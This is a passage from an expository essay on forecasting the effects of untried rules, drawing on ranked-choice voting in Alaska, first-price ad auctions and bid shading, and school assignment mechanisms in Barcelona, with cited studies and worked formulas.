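Voters' first choices may change with the rules. Under plurality voting, a Begich supporter who wants to keep Peltola out and expects Begich to finish third has a good reason to vote for Palin. Under instant-runoff voting, she can rank Begich first and Palin second, and her vote moves to Palin if Begich is eliminated. Old plurality totals can therefore understate support for candidates whom voters expected to lose.

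Instant-runoff voting doesn't remove the incentive to vote tactically, though. If 2,595 of Palin's voters had ranked Begich first, he would have finished one vote ahead of her. Based on the rankings voters gave, he would then have beaten Peltola in the final round. So Palin's supporters who preferred Begich to Peltola helped to elect Peltola by ranking their favourite first.

Baltz (2023), in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote*, derived the probability that a single ballot changes the winner of an instant runoff with any number of candidates. He found it very similar to the probability under plurality voting and concluded that neither system gives people more reason to vote tactically than the other. He also identified "indirect pivotality", in which ranking one candidate causes a different one to win. His derivation assumes that vote totals in one round are independent of those in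 the next, which he admitted is not entirely reasonable.

His result concerns incentives, and people may not act on them. According to *Simpler Than You Think* (2026), a study by Simmons and Waterbury found that ranked voting makes people less certain about whom to support and leaves them "neither sincere nor strategic". If that is right, a structural model that assumes sincere or strategic voters will miss some of their behaviour.

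Forecasters also can't learn from old ballots how many people will rank only one candidate, and that number varies a lot even under the same rules. In Alaska's 2026 race for governor, two of the Republican candidates made a video urging voters to rank "1-2-3, not JKT", meaning the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, and the sitting governor asked Republicans to "rank the red". Huang found that more than 67% of voters who put a Republican first also ranked a second choice, compared with only 25% of Kreiss-Tomkins's voters. His voters had less reason to rank anyone else because he was the only Democrat in the race and a front-runner.

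In 2022 one Republican, Palin, gave the opposite message. She attacked the ranking system and said she had voted only for herself, the Juneau Empire reported. A forecaster who measured how often Republicans ranked a second choice in that campaign would have measured a response to what their candidates were telling them at the time.

Ballots that rank only one candidate matter less when analyzing a finished election than when forecasting one. *Simpler Than You Think* covers 110 elections: 54 Democratic primaries in New York City in 2021, 52 races in Alaska in 2024, and four city council races in Portland, Oregon, that elected several members each. The paper uses several models of what voters might have preferred to fill in their exhausted ballots. In 107 of the 110 races, filling them in was very unlikely to change the outcome.

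The Alaska special election is not in that sample, but the same would probably have been true there. To win, Palin would have needed more than 73% of the 11,269 exhausted ballots, but she got 64% of the Begich ballots that did rank one of the finalists. However, this kind of exercise starts from the rankings voters provided, which a forecaster working from plurality records doesn't have.

Some cities also limit how many candidates a voter may rank. Dickerson and colleagues cut the ballots in their sample to the top three choices, the limit in Minneapolis, and got the same winner in 96.8% of the 1,073 races where the limit could have mattered. They noted that the limit may also change how people vote, since a voter with only three lines might use one on a stronger candidate whom she likes less. They could not measure this effect, because nobody knows how the same voters would have filled in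 a longer ballot.

### Candidates who stand or withdraw

Alaska changed both its primaries and its general elections in the same reform. Previously, candidates competed for their party's nomination. Now all candidates appear on one primary ballot, each voter picks one, and the top four advance to the November general election.

We cannot tell from the first choices of August 2022 alone who would have won under the old rules, because Palin and Begich could not both have been the Republican nominee. If voters had kept the same preferences, Peltola would have beaten Palin by about 3 points but lost to Begich by about 5, so the result would have depended on a Republican primary that never took place.

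The Democratic side might also have been different. Split Ticket's *Alaska* recounts that Al Gross, an independent who had run for the Senate in 2020 with Democratic support, finished in the top four in the June primary and then withdrew. Shortly before that primary, betting markets had Peltola at 33 to 1. We can't tell whether she would have won the Democratic nomination in a party primary, or whether Gross would have stayed in the race.

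Senator Lisa Murkowski's career shows how much the primary can matter. She lost the Republican primary in 2010 and kept her seat only as a write-in candidate in November (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). In the 2022 primary, she needed only to finish among the top four candidates of all parties to advance.

Changes like these make before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. *Simpler Than You Think* reports that after the switch to ranked ballots, the average margin of victory fell by 9.2 points (a relative drop of 31%) in New York City's primaries between 2017 and 2021, and by 11.4 points (42%) in Alaska between 2020 and 2024. The paper states that this comparison is not causal. In New York, the sitting mayor was running for re-election in 2017, while the office was open in 2021. In Alaska, the new primary could have narrowed margins by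 sending different candidates to November. The two figures combine the mechanical, behavioural and entry effects with everything else that changed, so a forecaster in another state couldn't just subtract 10 points from the usual margin.

Entry can also be deliberate. In May 2026, two days after joining the Republican Party, retired teacher Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. filed to run for the Senate against Alaska's Republican senator, Dan S. Sullivan. The state's elections director concluded that he meant to confuse voters and removed him from the ballot. Two courts overruled her, finding no state law that requires candidates to run in good faith (Hanson, 2026, *Trump Says Alaska’s ‘Two Dan Sullivans’ Ballot Is Confusing. Voters Agree?*). Daniel J. Sullivan has said running was his own decision. *The New York Times* reported that people working with the campaign of Peltola, who was by then running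 for the same seat, were involved in an effort to recruit him. The campaign denies this, and state and federal investigations are continuing.

In the August primary, the senator got 41.4% of the vote and his namesake got 2.5%. The namesake would have been eliminated in a Republican primary, but 2.5% was enough for third place, and the top four candidates advance to the November ballot. A model trained on Alaska's old elections would have had no examples of someone reaching the ballot this way.

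For a while it looked as if the second Sullivan's votes might decide the race. Partway through the count, he had 3,600 votes and Peltola led the senator by 637. Hanson (2026), in *Ranked-Choice Twist*, used the rankings the state had already published for most of the ballots to estimate the transfers. About 1,040 of the 3,600 votes would go to Peltola, 590 to the senator and 650 to another Republican, Gerald Heikes, while the remaining 1,320 ranked nobody else. Heikes's votes would then favour the senator by about 2,380 to 960, putting him ahead by 333. If all 3,600 had gone to the senator, he would have led by 2,963.

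About 51,000 early and absentee ballots were still uncounted, and they favoured Peltola. The certified result was 144,486 votes for her and 131,965 for the senator (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). She had 50.1% of first choices, so officials did not need to transfer any votes. The second Sullivan received 4,765 votes, far fewer than Peltola's lead of 12,521.

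### How forecasters fill the gap

Some well-known forecasts of the 2022 races favored candidates who lost. Just after the August primary, FiveThirtyEight gave Murkowski a 28% chance of keeping her Senate seat and gave her Republican challenger, Kelly Tshibaka, a 67% chance of winning it. Most analysts expected Murkowski to win because Democrats and independents would rank her above Tshibaka. In the House race, FiveThirtyEight gave Begich 46%, Palin 40% and Peltola 14%. Murkowski and Peltola won in November.

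The model may have mishandled the ranked count, but the Juneau Empire, which reported the figures, did not explain how the model treated second choices. The error may have had other causes, such as the polls or the model's estimate of how Republican the state was. Two misses also don't prove much, since a candidate with a 28% chance should win more than one time in four.

Split Ticket, a group of election analysts, explained its own mistake in more detail. It had rated Alaska's August special election safe for the Republicans, and on election day it still rated them likely to win. Afterwards it argued that, now that Alaska had ranked ballots, the state's politics was too local for a generic national House model. It based its November forecast on how Alaska's votes had shifted between past primaries and general elections, which made Peltola the favourite against Palin but the underdog against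 Begich. Making the forecast depend on who reaches the final round is sensible when the order of elimination is unknown.

In *Can Democrats win Alaska again?*, Logan Phillips of the forecasting site Race to the WH describes a model he built specifically for the same rematch. The model first estimates each candidate's share of first choices from polls, special election results, fundraising, experience and Google searches. It then eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers that candidate's votes, as the real count does. By then there was one ranked election in Alaska to learn from, while forecasters in August had none.

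A forecaster with no past ranked elections to learn from can ask voters for their second choices. Shortly before New York City's first citywide ranked election, the June 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, the polling firm Data for Progress asked 1,354 likely voters for their rankings and simulated the count. With three candidates left, Eric Adams had 38%, and Kathryn Garcia and Maya Wiley were tied at 31%. In the simulated final round, Adams beat Wiley 54% to 46% but lost to Garcia 48% to 52%. The firm said the race was too close to call. Many other polls had Adams comfortably beating Wiley in the final round, but he faced Garcia instead and won by only 0.8 points.

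Most polls of ranked races report a single margin of error, as if there were only two candidates. Rosenman and Liang tested how well this works by drawing random samples from the actual ballots of Alaska's 2022 special election. Each sample simulated a poll with no biased respondents and no voters changing their minds. For each sample size, they drew 500,000 samples and ran the instant runoff on every one.

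Begich, who came last in the actual election, was the most common winner in samples of fewer than about 50 voters. Palin won about 25% of polls with 10 or 20 respondents and about 28% of polls with 150 or 200, so larger samples at first made this wrong result more likely. Neither can happen in an unbiased poll of a two-candidate race. Both happened here because Begich and Palin were less than 3 points apart on first choices. Even a perfect poll of 1,000 voters would put Begich ahead of Palin about 13% of the time, and most of those polls would show him beating Peltola.

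Their remedy is to estimate each candidate's chance of winning directly. Let $n_1, \dots, n_{15}$ be the number of respondents who gave each of the 15 possible ballots. The method starts by assuming that any mix of the 15 is equally plausible, and then updates on the poll, which gives

$$(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{15}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1 + n_1, \dots, 1 + n_{15}).$$

Each $\pi_j$ is the unknown share of all voters who would cast ballot $j$, and the Dirichlet distribution measures how plausible each set of shares is. For example, if 150 of 1,000 respondents ranked Begich first, Palin second, and no one else, the average estimate of that group's share is 151/1,015, or 14.9%. The analyst draws thousands of sets of shares from this distribution and runs the instant runoff on each. A candidate's estimated probability of winning the election is the fraction of draws she wins.

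The Bayesian method works better than putting intervals around each margin. When Rosenman and Liang built a standard 95% confidence region for the five margins from samples of 1,400 Alaskan voters, 97% of the regions were consistent with a win for any of the three candidates. But the Bayesian method still accounts only for the error from polling a limited number of people. It treats each answer as the ballot the person will cast, so it can't allow for someone who gives a pollster a full ranking and then ranks only one candidate on election day.

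### Simulating rankings before a reform

The most ambitious approach is to construct rankings from single-choice records, which a city must do if it wants a forecast before adopting ranked ballots. Cannon and Rosenman (2026), in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, did this for Los Angeles, where a commission was considering ranked ballots for the City Council. They used the 2022 mayoral race, in which Karen Bass and Rick Caruso advanced from a 12-candidate primary to the November election. They divided the six most popular candidates into a progressive group, which included Bass, and a moderate group, which included Caruso.

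They generated ranked ballots for each of more than 900 precincts. If Bass received twice as many votes as Caruso in a precinct in November, twice as many of its simulated ballots favoured the progressive group as favoured the other group. If Bass received three times as many primary votes as Gina Viola, another progressive, three times as many of those progressive ballots put Bass ahead of Viola as put Viola ahead. They also estimated how consistently voters would rank their own group first. They then drew 300,000 random district maps for each of four council sizes, from 15 to 33 seats, and ran an instant runoff in every district.

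Only Bass and Caruso ever won a district, in nearly the same pattern as when the researchers simply compared the two candidates' November votes. They concluded that instant-runoff voting would probably not change outcomes much in this case, though it would remove the need for a low-turnout primary. They also simulated five districts that each elect three members by a proportional form of ranked voting, in which 25% of the vote is enough for a seat. Bass and Caruso each won a seat in every district, and the third usually went to Viola.

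Los Angeles had better data on second choices than Alaska did. Everyone who voted for a losing candidate in the primary and came back in November had to choose between Bass and Caruso, so the totals contain some information about second choices. But the totals don't link each person's two votes, and some people voted in only one of the elections. The simulated rankings depend heavily on the assumption that voters think in terms of the two groups. A similar assumption in Alaska would have put Begich and Palin in the same group, but half of Begich's voters ranked either Peltola or nobody after him.

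The simulation also does not account for changes in who runs. The researchers acknowledged that different candidates would run in each district, and used Bass and Caruso as stand-ins for progressives and moderates. Ranked voting without a primary might also attract people who would not have run under the old system, as Alaska's new primary did. In spring 2026 the commission recommended ranked voting, but the City Council declined to put it on that year's ballot, so Los Angeles has no ranked election against which to check the simulated ballots.

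## Can bids from one auction format predict another?

Auctions make a cleaner test than elections because the seller publishes the rules, software records every bid, and a seller who changes the format soon finds out how bidders respond. An analyst can read bidders' values directly from second-price records, but has to infer them from the bids in first-price records before using those records to predict another format.

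### From bids back to values

The economists Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong published a way to do this in 2000, and Aryal, Gabrielli and Vuong (2014), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auction Models*, restate it. Take a bidder with value $v$ who faces $n-1$ rivals. Let $G(b)$ be the probability that a given rival bids below $b$, and let $g(b)$ be the density of rival bids, which measures how closely they cluster around $b$. Our bidder wins if every rival bids less than she does, so her expected profit is

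$$(v - b)\,G(b)^{n-1}.$$

If she raises her bid slightly, she wins a few more auctions but pays more in all those she would have won anyway. At her best bid the two effects cancel out. Setting the slope to zero and solving for $v$ gives

$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}.$$

The last term is her *bid shading*, the amount by which she bids below her value. An analyst can estimate it from recorded bids without solving for the equilibrium strategy.

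We can check the formula on two bidders whose bids are uniform between 0 and 1/2. Then $G(b) = 2b$ and $g(b) = 2$, so $v = b + 2b/2 = 2b$. This inverts the strategy derived earlier, in which each bidder bids half their value. The recovered values are uniform between 0 and 1, which gives the correct second-price revenue of 1/3. Applying the second-price rule to the old bids would give only 1/6.

With real bids, the density is hard to estimate. Suppose a seller has 1,000 bids from two-bidder auctions, of which 600 are below \$3.00 and 50 are between \$2.90 and \$3.10. Then $G$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, so someone who bid \$3.00 has an estimated value of \$5.40. If 40 bids had fallen in that band instead of 50, the estimate would be \$6.00. Aryal and colleagues point out that the standard estimator also performs poorly near the highest and lowest bids, and that it needs far more data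 when the items differ in many ways.

The formula requires the analyst to know how many bidders there are. If bids are uniformly distributed from zero upwards, a bid of 0.40 implies a value of 0.80 with one rival, 0.60 with two and 0.50 with four. The basic version also assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, draw their values independently from the same distribution, and have *private values*, meaning that learning what rivals think would not change a bidder's own value. That last assumption is doubtful for an oil field, where a rival's low estimate suggests there is less oil. Gimenes and Guerre (2019) relax it in *Nonparametric identification of an interdependent value model with buyer covariates* and can still predict second-price revenue from first-price bids if the data meet a testable condition.

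The most demanding assumption is equilibrium play, in which each bidder knows how her rivals bid and responds optimally. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) replaces this with the assumption that bidders know only a few summary facts about rival bids and guard against the worst case. This model also translates a set of bids into a single distribution of values, but it uses a different formula, so the values an analyst recovers depend partly on how she thinks bidders reason.

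### Online advertising changes its rules

When someone opens a web page, an exchange often auctions the advertising space on it before it finishes loading. Companies called demand-side platforms bid on behalf of advertisers. *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of these auctions were second-price until 2018. The major exchanges began moving to first-price auctions in 2017, and Google followed in 2019. One reason was transparency, since the winner now pays exactly what it bid. Another was that second-price auctions worked badly with header bidding, in which a publisher offers the same space to several exchanges at once.

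A forecaster could have started with two simple predictions of the effect. Applying the new rule to the old bids implies that prices rise from the second-highest bid to the highest, while revenue equivalence implies that average prices stay the same.

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke and colleagues, 2021) compares publishers on the exchange Xandr that had switched auction formats with others that had not yet done so. The day after each of four switches, the price per ad sold had risen by 73%, 34%, 41% and 63%. A second method, using a synthetic comparison group, gave smaller estimates. The increase faded within 30 to 60 days after the later switches, but not after the first. It also varied between bidders, from 39% for one group to 84% for another. The prediction that prices would not change was therefore badly wrong in the first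 weeks, but about right after two months for the later switches.

Goke and colleagues suggested that bidders had gradually learned how much to shade. Alcobendas and Zeithammer's *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (2023) tested that explanation with individual bids from a different platform, which moved all its US auctions to first-price at once in early 2019. They first compared a large American website with sites in foreign markets that had not yet switched. Prices and revenue rose and then returned to their old levels after about five weeks, much as they had on Xandr.

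They then followed the same bidder, bidding to show the same ad in the same place on the same page, from one month before the switch to three months after. The average bid fell by only about 5%. To judge whether this was enough, they worked out a lower bound on the value behind each new bid. They assumed only that a bidder prefers the bid she makes to any lower one, given her chances of winning. If $P(b)$ is the probability that a bid of $b$ wins, then for any lower bid $b'$

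$$(v - b)\,P(b) \ge (v - b')\,P(b').$$

Suppose that in a first-price auction a \$4 bid wins half the time and a \$3 bid would win 40% of the time. Bidding \$4 instead of \$3 makes sense only if the ad is worth at least \$8. If the same bidder bid \$5 under the second-price rules, when bids equalled values, she is now bidding as if the ad's value had risen by at least 60%.

For the average ad in the study, bidders behaved as if the value had risen by at least 30%. Bids on about three quarters of the ads were still too high after three months, with no sign of improvement. Something else must have brought prices back down. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that the same bidders may have shaded more on new ads, or that other bidders changed their bids or left. The study covered only long-running ads with many bids, and perhaps nobody was paying much attention to those.

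These bids also show how the formula for recovering values can fail. An analyst with only the first-price records would have assumed equilibrium play, inferred values that were much too high for most of these ads, and overestimated what a return to second-price auctions would earn. Alcobendas and Zeithammer could detect the error only because they had bids from both formats. Second-price records are also a reliable guide to values only if they come from a true second-price auction. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) simulates a *soft floor*, a threshold below which the winner pays its own bid, and finds that bidders with low values then shade their bids.

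### Software that learns how much to shade

Exchanges helped bidders through the change with temporary services such as Google's Bid Translation Service, which Google withdrew in May 2020. Demand-side platforms also built their own systems. Zhou and colleagues describe one at Verizon Media, which handled hundreds of billions of bid requests a day.

The platform first estimates the value $V$ of showing an ad, which is what it would have bid in a second-price auction. A neural network then predicts the *minimum winning price* $\hat b$, the highest competing bid, from features $x$ such as the website, the device and the hour. Its output is a whole probability distribution, and the system searches for the bid that maximizes

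$$(V - b)\Pr(\hat b < b \mid x).$$

This is the bidder's problem from the start of the section, with a learned distribution in place of $G(b)^{n-1}$. The researchers trained the network on seven days of bids and tested it on an eighth. When the exchange revealed the minimum winning price after each auction, the best version earned 9.7% more surplus (value minus price, summed over the auctions won) than the system already in use. When the exchange revealed only who had won, the gain was 5.3% over the system used for those exchanges. In a live test on randomly assigned traffic, surplus rose 14.3%.

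The network is a reduced-form predictor of other bidders' behaviour under first-price rules, so it would be little use for predicting prices after a return to second-price auctions. Rivals would stop shading their bids, and the network's predictions, learned from shaded bids, would be too low.

### Treating bidders as learners

If bidders take months to adjust, a forecaster might do better to model the adjustment than to assume that it has already happened. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tried this on two weeks of data from Microsoft's search advertising auctions, covering thousands of bidders on 13 keywords. They assumed that each advertiser has a fixed value per click and adjusts its bid a little each hour in whichever direction would have raised its profit:

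$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\,u_t'(b_t).$$

Here $u_t'(b_t)$ is the slope of the hour's profit at the current bid, and $\eta$ sets the step size. They estimated each advertiser's value by looking for values that give its past bids low *regret*, the extra profit it could have made by always making the best single bid. They then chose the $\eta$ that best fitted its past bids.

They compared this model with standard machine learning models that predict future bids from past bids. One test used the last 10% of each advertiser's hours. In the other, the models trained on night-time bids and predicted daytime bids, using 762 days from 260 bidders when the daytime bids were clearly higher. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid.

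| Model | Last 10% of hours | Daytime bids after training on nights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual learner | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Bidder who always plays the best reply to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Prophet (Facebook's forecasting tool) | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Random forest | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear model | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Neural network | 11.7% | 22.6% |

The two columns cover different bidders and forecast lengths, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The machine learning models did slightly better than the learner model when conditions stayed the same, but when bids shifted, the learner model's error was 2.6 points lower than the best machine learning model's. The more traditional model, which assumes bidders immediately play their best reply, did badly in the first test and no better than machine learning in the second.

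The learner model's advantage came partly from extra information. Even during the hours it was forecasting, its inputs included how many clicks each possible bid would have brought in the previous hour, and at what cost. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network similar information, its error in the second test fell to only slightly above the learner model's.

The experiment did not test a change of format, because the auction rules were the same by day and by night. Click and cost figures depend on how rivals bid, so they would not exist yet for a format that nobody has used, and the forecaster would have to simulate all the bidders together. The model also assumes that advertisers care only about profit from clicks. Allowing for advertisers who aim for a certain level of visibility reduced the error in the first test from 12.0% to 10.8%.

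### A range instead of a single number

Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, ask how far off a forecast could be if bidders are only nearly rational. They assume *ε-equilibrium* rather than exact equilibrium in both the old and new auctions, meaning that no bidder could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by bidding differently. Their algorithm searches for the values and bids that fit the old records and give the lowest or highest revenue under the new rules. Computing these limits exactly is intractable in general, so the algorithm approximates them.

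The method was tested on 1,000 simulated values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with each bidder in a two-bidder first-price auction bidding half her value. One task was to predict the revenue of a second-price auction. With $\varepsilon$ at 0, the predicted revenue is the usual 1/3. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the range of predicted revenues is far wider than the sampling error.

In the second-price auction, a bidder who bids $\Delta$ below her value is worse off only if her rival's bid falls in the gap. This happens with probability $\Delta$ and costs her $\Delta/2$ on average, so her expected loss is $\Delta^2/2$. A loss of 0.01, only 6% of a bidder's average profit of 1/6, therefore allows $\Delta$ to be as large as 0.14. If both bidders underbid by that much, revenue falls by up to about 0.14, which is more than 40% of the expected 1/3. The worst case is lower by a similar amount again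 because the analyst could also have misread the old bids, which may have come from people with lower values who were bidding too much.

The researchers also started from a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5. All losing bids are equally good for a bidder whose value is below 0.5, so her bid shows only that her value is below that price. The range of forecasts was therefore very wide for auctions with a lower minimum price and narrower for those with a higher one.

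The method represents the uncertainty in forecasts better but does not make them more accurate, and the analyst still has to choose $\varepsilon$. Choosing a small $\varepsilon$ also means assuming that mistakes cost bidders little. Peysakhovich and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes can be systematic and costly, and the persistent overbidding after the advertising switch may be an example.

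### What are the bidders trying to achieve?

Revenue equivalence assumes that bidders maximize profit, but a demand-side platform usually has a fixed advertising budget, and its clients judge it on return per dollar. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, studied bidders who maximize return on investment, $(v-p)/p$, where $v$ is the bidder's value and $p$ is the price paid. They had no field data, so they solved for the equilibria and simulated bidding algorithms that learn by trial and error.

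In a second-price auction, these bidders still bid their values. In a first-price auction they shade much more than profit-maximizers do, because a lower price helps them twice, by raising the gain and by shrinking the amount they divide it by. With two bidders, uniform values and a minimum price of 0.05, the equilibrium bid is

$$b = \frac{v}{1 + \ln(v/0.05)}.$$

A bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25, while a profit-maximizer would bid about 0.50. This formula gives an expected revenue of 0.18, compared with 0.34 in the second-price auction, a drop of about 45%. Their formula for larger auctions implies a drop of about 22% with three bidders and 6% with five. The researchers found that revenue falls by 30% when one of two bidders maximizes return on investment and the other maximizes profit.

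Bichler and colleagues also checked whether learning itself could lower revenue. Banchio and Skrzypacz found in 2022 that two copies of a Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a running score for every possible bid and usually picks the bid with the highest score, settled on low bids in first-price auctions as if they were colluding. Bichler's team reproduced the result, but it mostly disappeared when they changed the algorithm's starting scores or paired it with a different kind of algorithm. In simulations with three bidders whose values changed every round, a standard learning algorithm reached the equilibrium bids over 10 million rounds. Revenue differed between the formats because of the bidders' objectives, and learning did not remove the difference. Real markets may change too quickly for bidders to get that much practice under stable conditions.

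Both kinds of bidder bid their values in a second-price auction, so their records look identical. But with two bidders, forecasts for a first-price auction differ by 45% depending on which kind they are. To choose between those forecasts, an exchange could have asked the demand-side platforms what their clients pay them to achieve.

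## What must be known to predict the effect of rules never tried?

How much a forecaster has to know depends on the question. To forecast a first-price auction, an advertising exchange needs to know what its bidders are trying to maximize, but it can ignore many other facts about them. In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Heckman (2010) divides policy questions into three tasks: evaluating a policy that has already been in force, forecasting its effect in another setting, and forecasting the effect of a policy that nobody has ever tried.

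Suppose a government runs a randomised trial in which a lottery gives half of the school leavers in one region a €1,000 discount on college tuition. Of the winners, 43% enrol, compared with 40% of the others. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so apart from sampling error the 3-percentage-point difference is the effect of the discount. This completes the first task with hardly any assumptions about why people go to college. A natural experiment, in which an accident or an administrative rule decides who gets the discount, also works if it assigns the discount as if at random.

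A trial in one region isn't enough for the second task, because it can't show how the discount's effect varies between regions. The discount may matter less where most students live with their parents and have money to spare. The third task is difficult because the trial tested only one discount. Todd and Wolpin (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, point out that varying a trial's design much is often too expensive, so most trials test a single version of a programme and the government learns little about the alternatives.

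Trials also need people who are outside the policy. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005) note in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation* that methods built on comparison groups don't help with policies in which everybody takes part. A state can't give half its voters a ranked ballot and the other half a plurality ballot in the same race. It can only compare itself with other states, which brings back Bodalecia's problem.

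### When a little theory is enough

In 1953 Marschak pointed out that many policy questions don't require a full model of the economy, an idea Heckman calls *Marschak's maxim*. A forecaster needs only the combinations of parameters that the question depends on, provided that those combinations stay the same when the policy changes.

Suppose the government is now considering a tax credit for graduates, worth €1,000 to each of them, in a country that has never had one. In the simplest model, a person goes to college if

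$$Y_1 - Y_0 - C > 0,$$

where $Y_1$ is what she expects to earn over her life with a degree, $Y_0$ is what she expects to earn without one, and $C$ is the cost of going, including tuition and any dislike of studying. The credit adds €1,000 to $Y_1$, and the discount in the trial took €1,000 off $C$. Both raise the left-hand side by the same amount, so they change the same people's decisions, and the credit should also raise enrolment from 40% to 43%. Heckman makes this argument about a study of college choice by Cameron and Taber. Variation in tuition can predict the response to a change in the returns to college even if those returns have never varied.

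The forecaster doesn't need to know what anyone earns or how much anyone dislikes studying. The same figures also give the cost of the credit, which is €430 per school leaver (43% of €1,000), compared with €400 in a purely mechanical calculation. They also give a rough measure of its value. The 40% who would have enrolled anyway gain €1,000 each. The other 3% needed between nothing and €1,000 to enrol, so if those amounts are spread evenly, they gain €500 on average. The total gain is €415 per school leaver, €15 less than the cost, leaving aside any benefit to the rest of society.

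Economists call the numbers that are enough to answer a question like this *sufficient statistics*. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a review, describes them as the modern version of Marschak's maxim, but only for policy changes near those already observed. The response to a €1,000 discount is weak evidence of the response to a €20,000 credit. The forecast also assumes that people treat a discount and a credit alike. A student who can't borrow may care more about tuition due in September than about a credit that arrives after graduation. And a credit of 2% of earnings would be worth more to high earners, so the forecaster would have to know how much the people on the verge of enrolling expect to earn.

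### School places in Barcelona

Replacing the whole mechanism usually leaves no such shortcut, because nothing in the old data is equivalent to the new rules. The forecaster then has to build a structural model, which means specifying what people may want and believe and estimating the preferences that best explain their recorded actions under the current rules. The forecaster then solves the model again under the new rules to predict how people will act.

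School choice shows why the estimation step is necessary. Many cities have assigned pupils by the *Boston mechanism*, in which each family submits a ranked list of schools. In the first round, every school considers only the families who put it first and fills its places by priority, breaking ties by lottery. These assignments are final. In the second round, schools with places left consider the remaining families who put them second, and so on.

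Suppose a family values school A at 100, school B at 80, and any school with places left at the end at 20. Both A and B will fill up in the first round. If the family puts A first, it has a 30% chance of getting in, and its expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. If it puts B first, it has a 90% chance, and its expected value is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74. So it puts B first, although it prefers A. An analyst who took this list as the family's true preferences would predict that it would put B first under any other mechanism.

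Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, studied this problem in Barcelona, where families of three-year-olds could rank up to 10 of more than 300 schools. A child got 40 priority points for having a sibling at the school and 30 for living in its zone. In 2006, 93% of children got their family's first choice, but that may not have been the school the family liked best. For 41% of families, at least one other school was better than their first choice in all three respects the researchers could measure, with higher test scores, lower fees and a shorter distance from home. These families had five such schools on average, and only 14% of those schools offered a better chance of admission than their first choice did. Families seem to have avoided ranking good schools first because their children were unlikely to get in.

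In the model, how much a family values a school depends on the school's quality and fees, its distance from home, whether a sibling goes there, and the family's own taste. The model has two types of families. Non-strategic families list schools in their true order of preference. Strategic families know their chances of admission at each school and choose the list with the highest expected value.

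There are about 8.9 × 10²⁴ possible lists, too many to search one by one. But a school listed third matters only if the first two have turned the child down, so the researchers could find the best list by solving for the last line first and working backwards. They then searched for the preferences and mix of types that made the actual 2006 lists most likely.

Strategic and non-strategic families behave differently near the border between zones. A family that ignores its chances of admission should list much the same schools as its neighbours across the border, while a strategic family will list different ones because its priority points change there. The estimates imply that 96% of families were strategic. Separating the types this way assumes that, within a zone, strategic families don't live systematically closer to particular schools than non-strategic ones do.

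The researchers then replaced the Boston mechanism with two others. Under *deferred acceptance*, places are provisional until the end, so a child with higher priority who applies in a later round can still displace one who applied earlier. A family therefore loses nothing by trying for its favourite first. Under *top trading cycles*, each child starts with a claim to the school where she has the highest priority, and the procedure finds rings of families who would all do better by swapping claims. Listing schools in true order of preference is the best strategy under both mechanisms, so the researchers could use the estimated preferences as the new lists, without predicting new strategies or explaining why some families had been strategic and others not.

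| | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in welfare per family | – | −€1,020 | +€460 |
| Families who gain | – | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| Families who lose | – | 33.0% | 21.5% |
| Children who get a school in their own zone | 65.1% | 70.1% | 58.4% |
| Children who get their favourite school, if it is outside their zone | 47.2% | 41.8% | 58.9% |

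Deferred acceptance does worse even though it lets families rank schools honestly. Under the Boston mechanism, a family that badly wants a popular school can risk ranking it first, while one that only mildly prefers it will put a safer school first, so places tend to go to the families who value them most. Deferred acceptance removes that risk and gives more weight to priority points, which keeps children in their own zones. Top trading cycles lets families trade those priorities.

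The effects vary widely across families, with a standard deviation of €7,180 for the first change and €9,630 for the second. The euro figures also depend on how strongly each group of parents reacts to school fees. In the model's own units, parents who did not finish high school lose the most from deferred acceptance, 9.9 against 5.7 for those who only finished high school. In euros they lose less than that group, €1,000 against €1,830.

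Calsamiglia and colleagues also checked their model on the lists from 2007, after the city had abruptly redrawn its school zones, and it fitted well. The city kept the Boston mechanism that year, so the check supports the estimates of how families respond to priorities but doesn't directly test the forecasts for the other two mechanisms. Those forecasts assume that families realize honesty has become the best strategy. They also leave out families who move house when the value of an address changes, and such moves would be an entry effect in each zone.

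The effects of other reforms are harder to predict, because the new rules may allow several outcomes. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) covers models that don't predict a single outcome. The analyst must state how outcomes come about in the new environment, and may need to add restrictions that the old data cannot supply. Under deferred acceptance, the rules and the honest lists determine the outcome, but if a new auction or voting method has several equilibria, the analyst has to decide which one people will reach.

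### The case for each side

Many economists distrust models like the one for Barcelona and prefer trials and natural experiments, partly because of past results. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took data from a randomised trial of a US job training programme, replaced the control group with people from national surveys, and applied the standard statistical corrections. By Todd and Wolpin's account, the corrected estimates differed widely from each other and from the trial's result. Heckman also recalls structural estimates of the effects of taxes and wages on labour supply that were "sometimes absurd".

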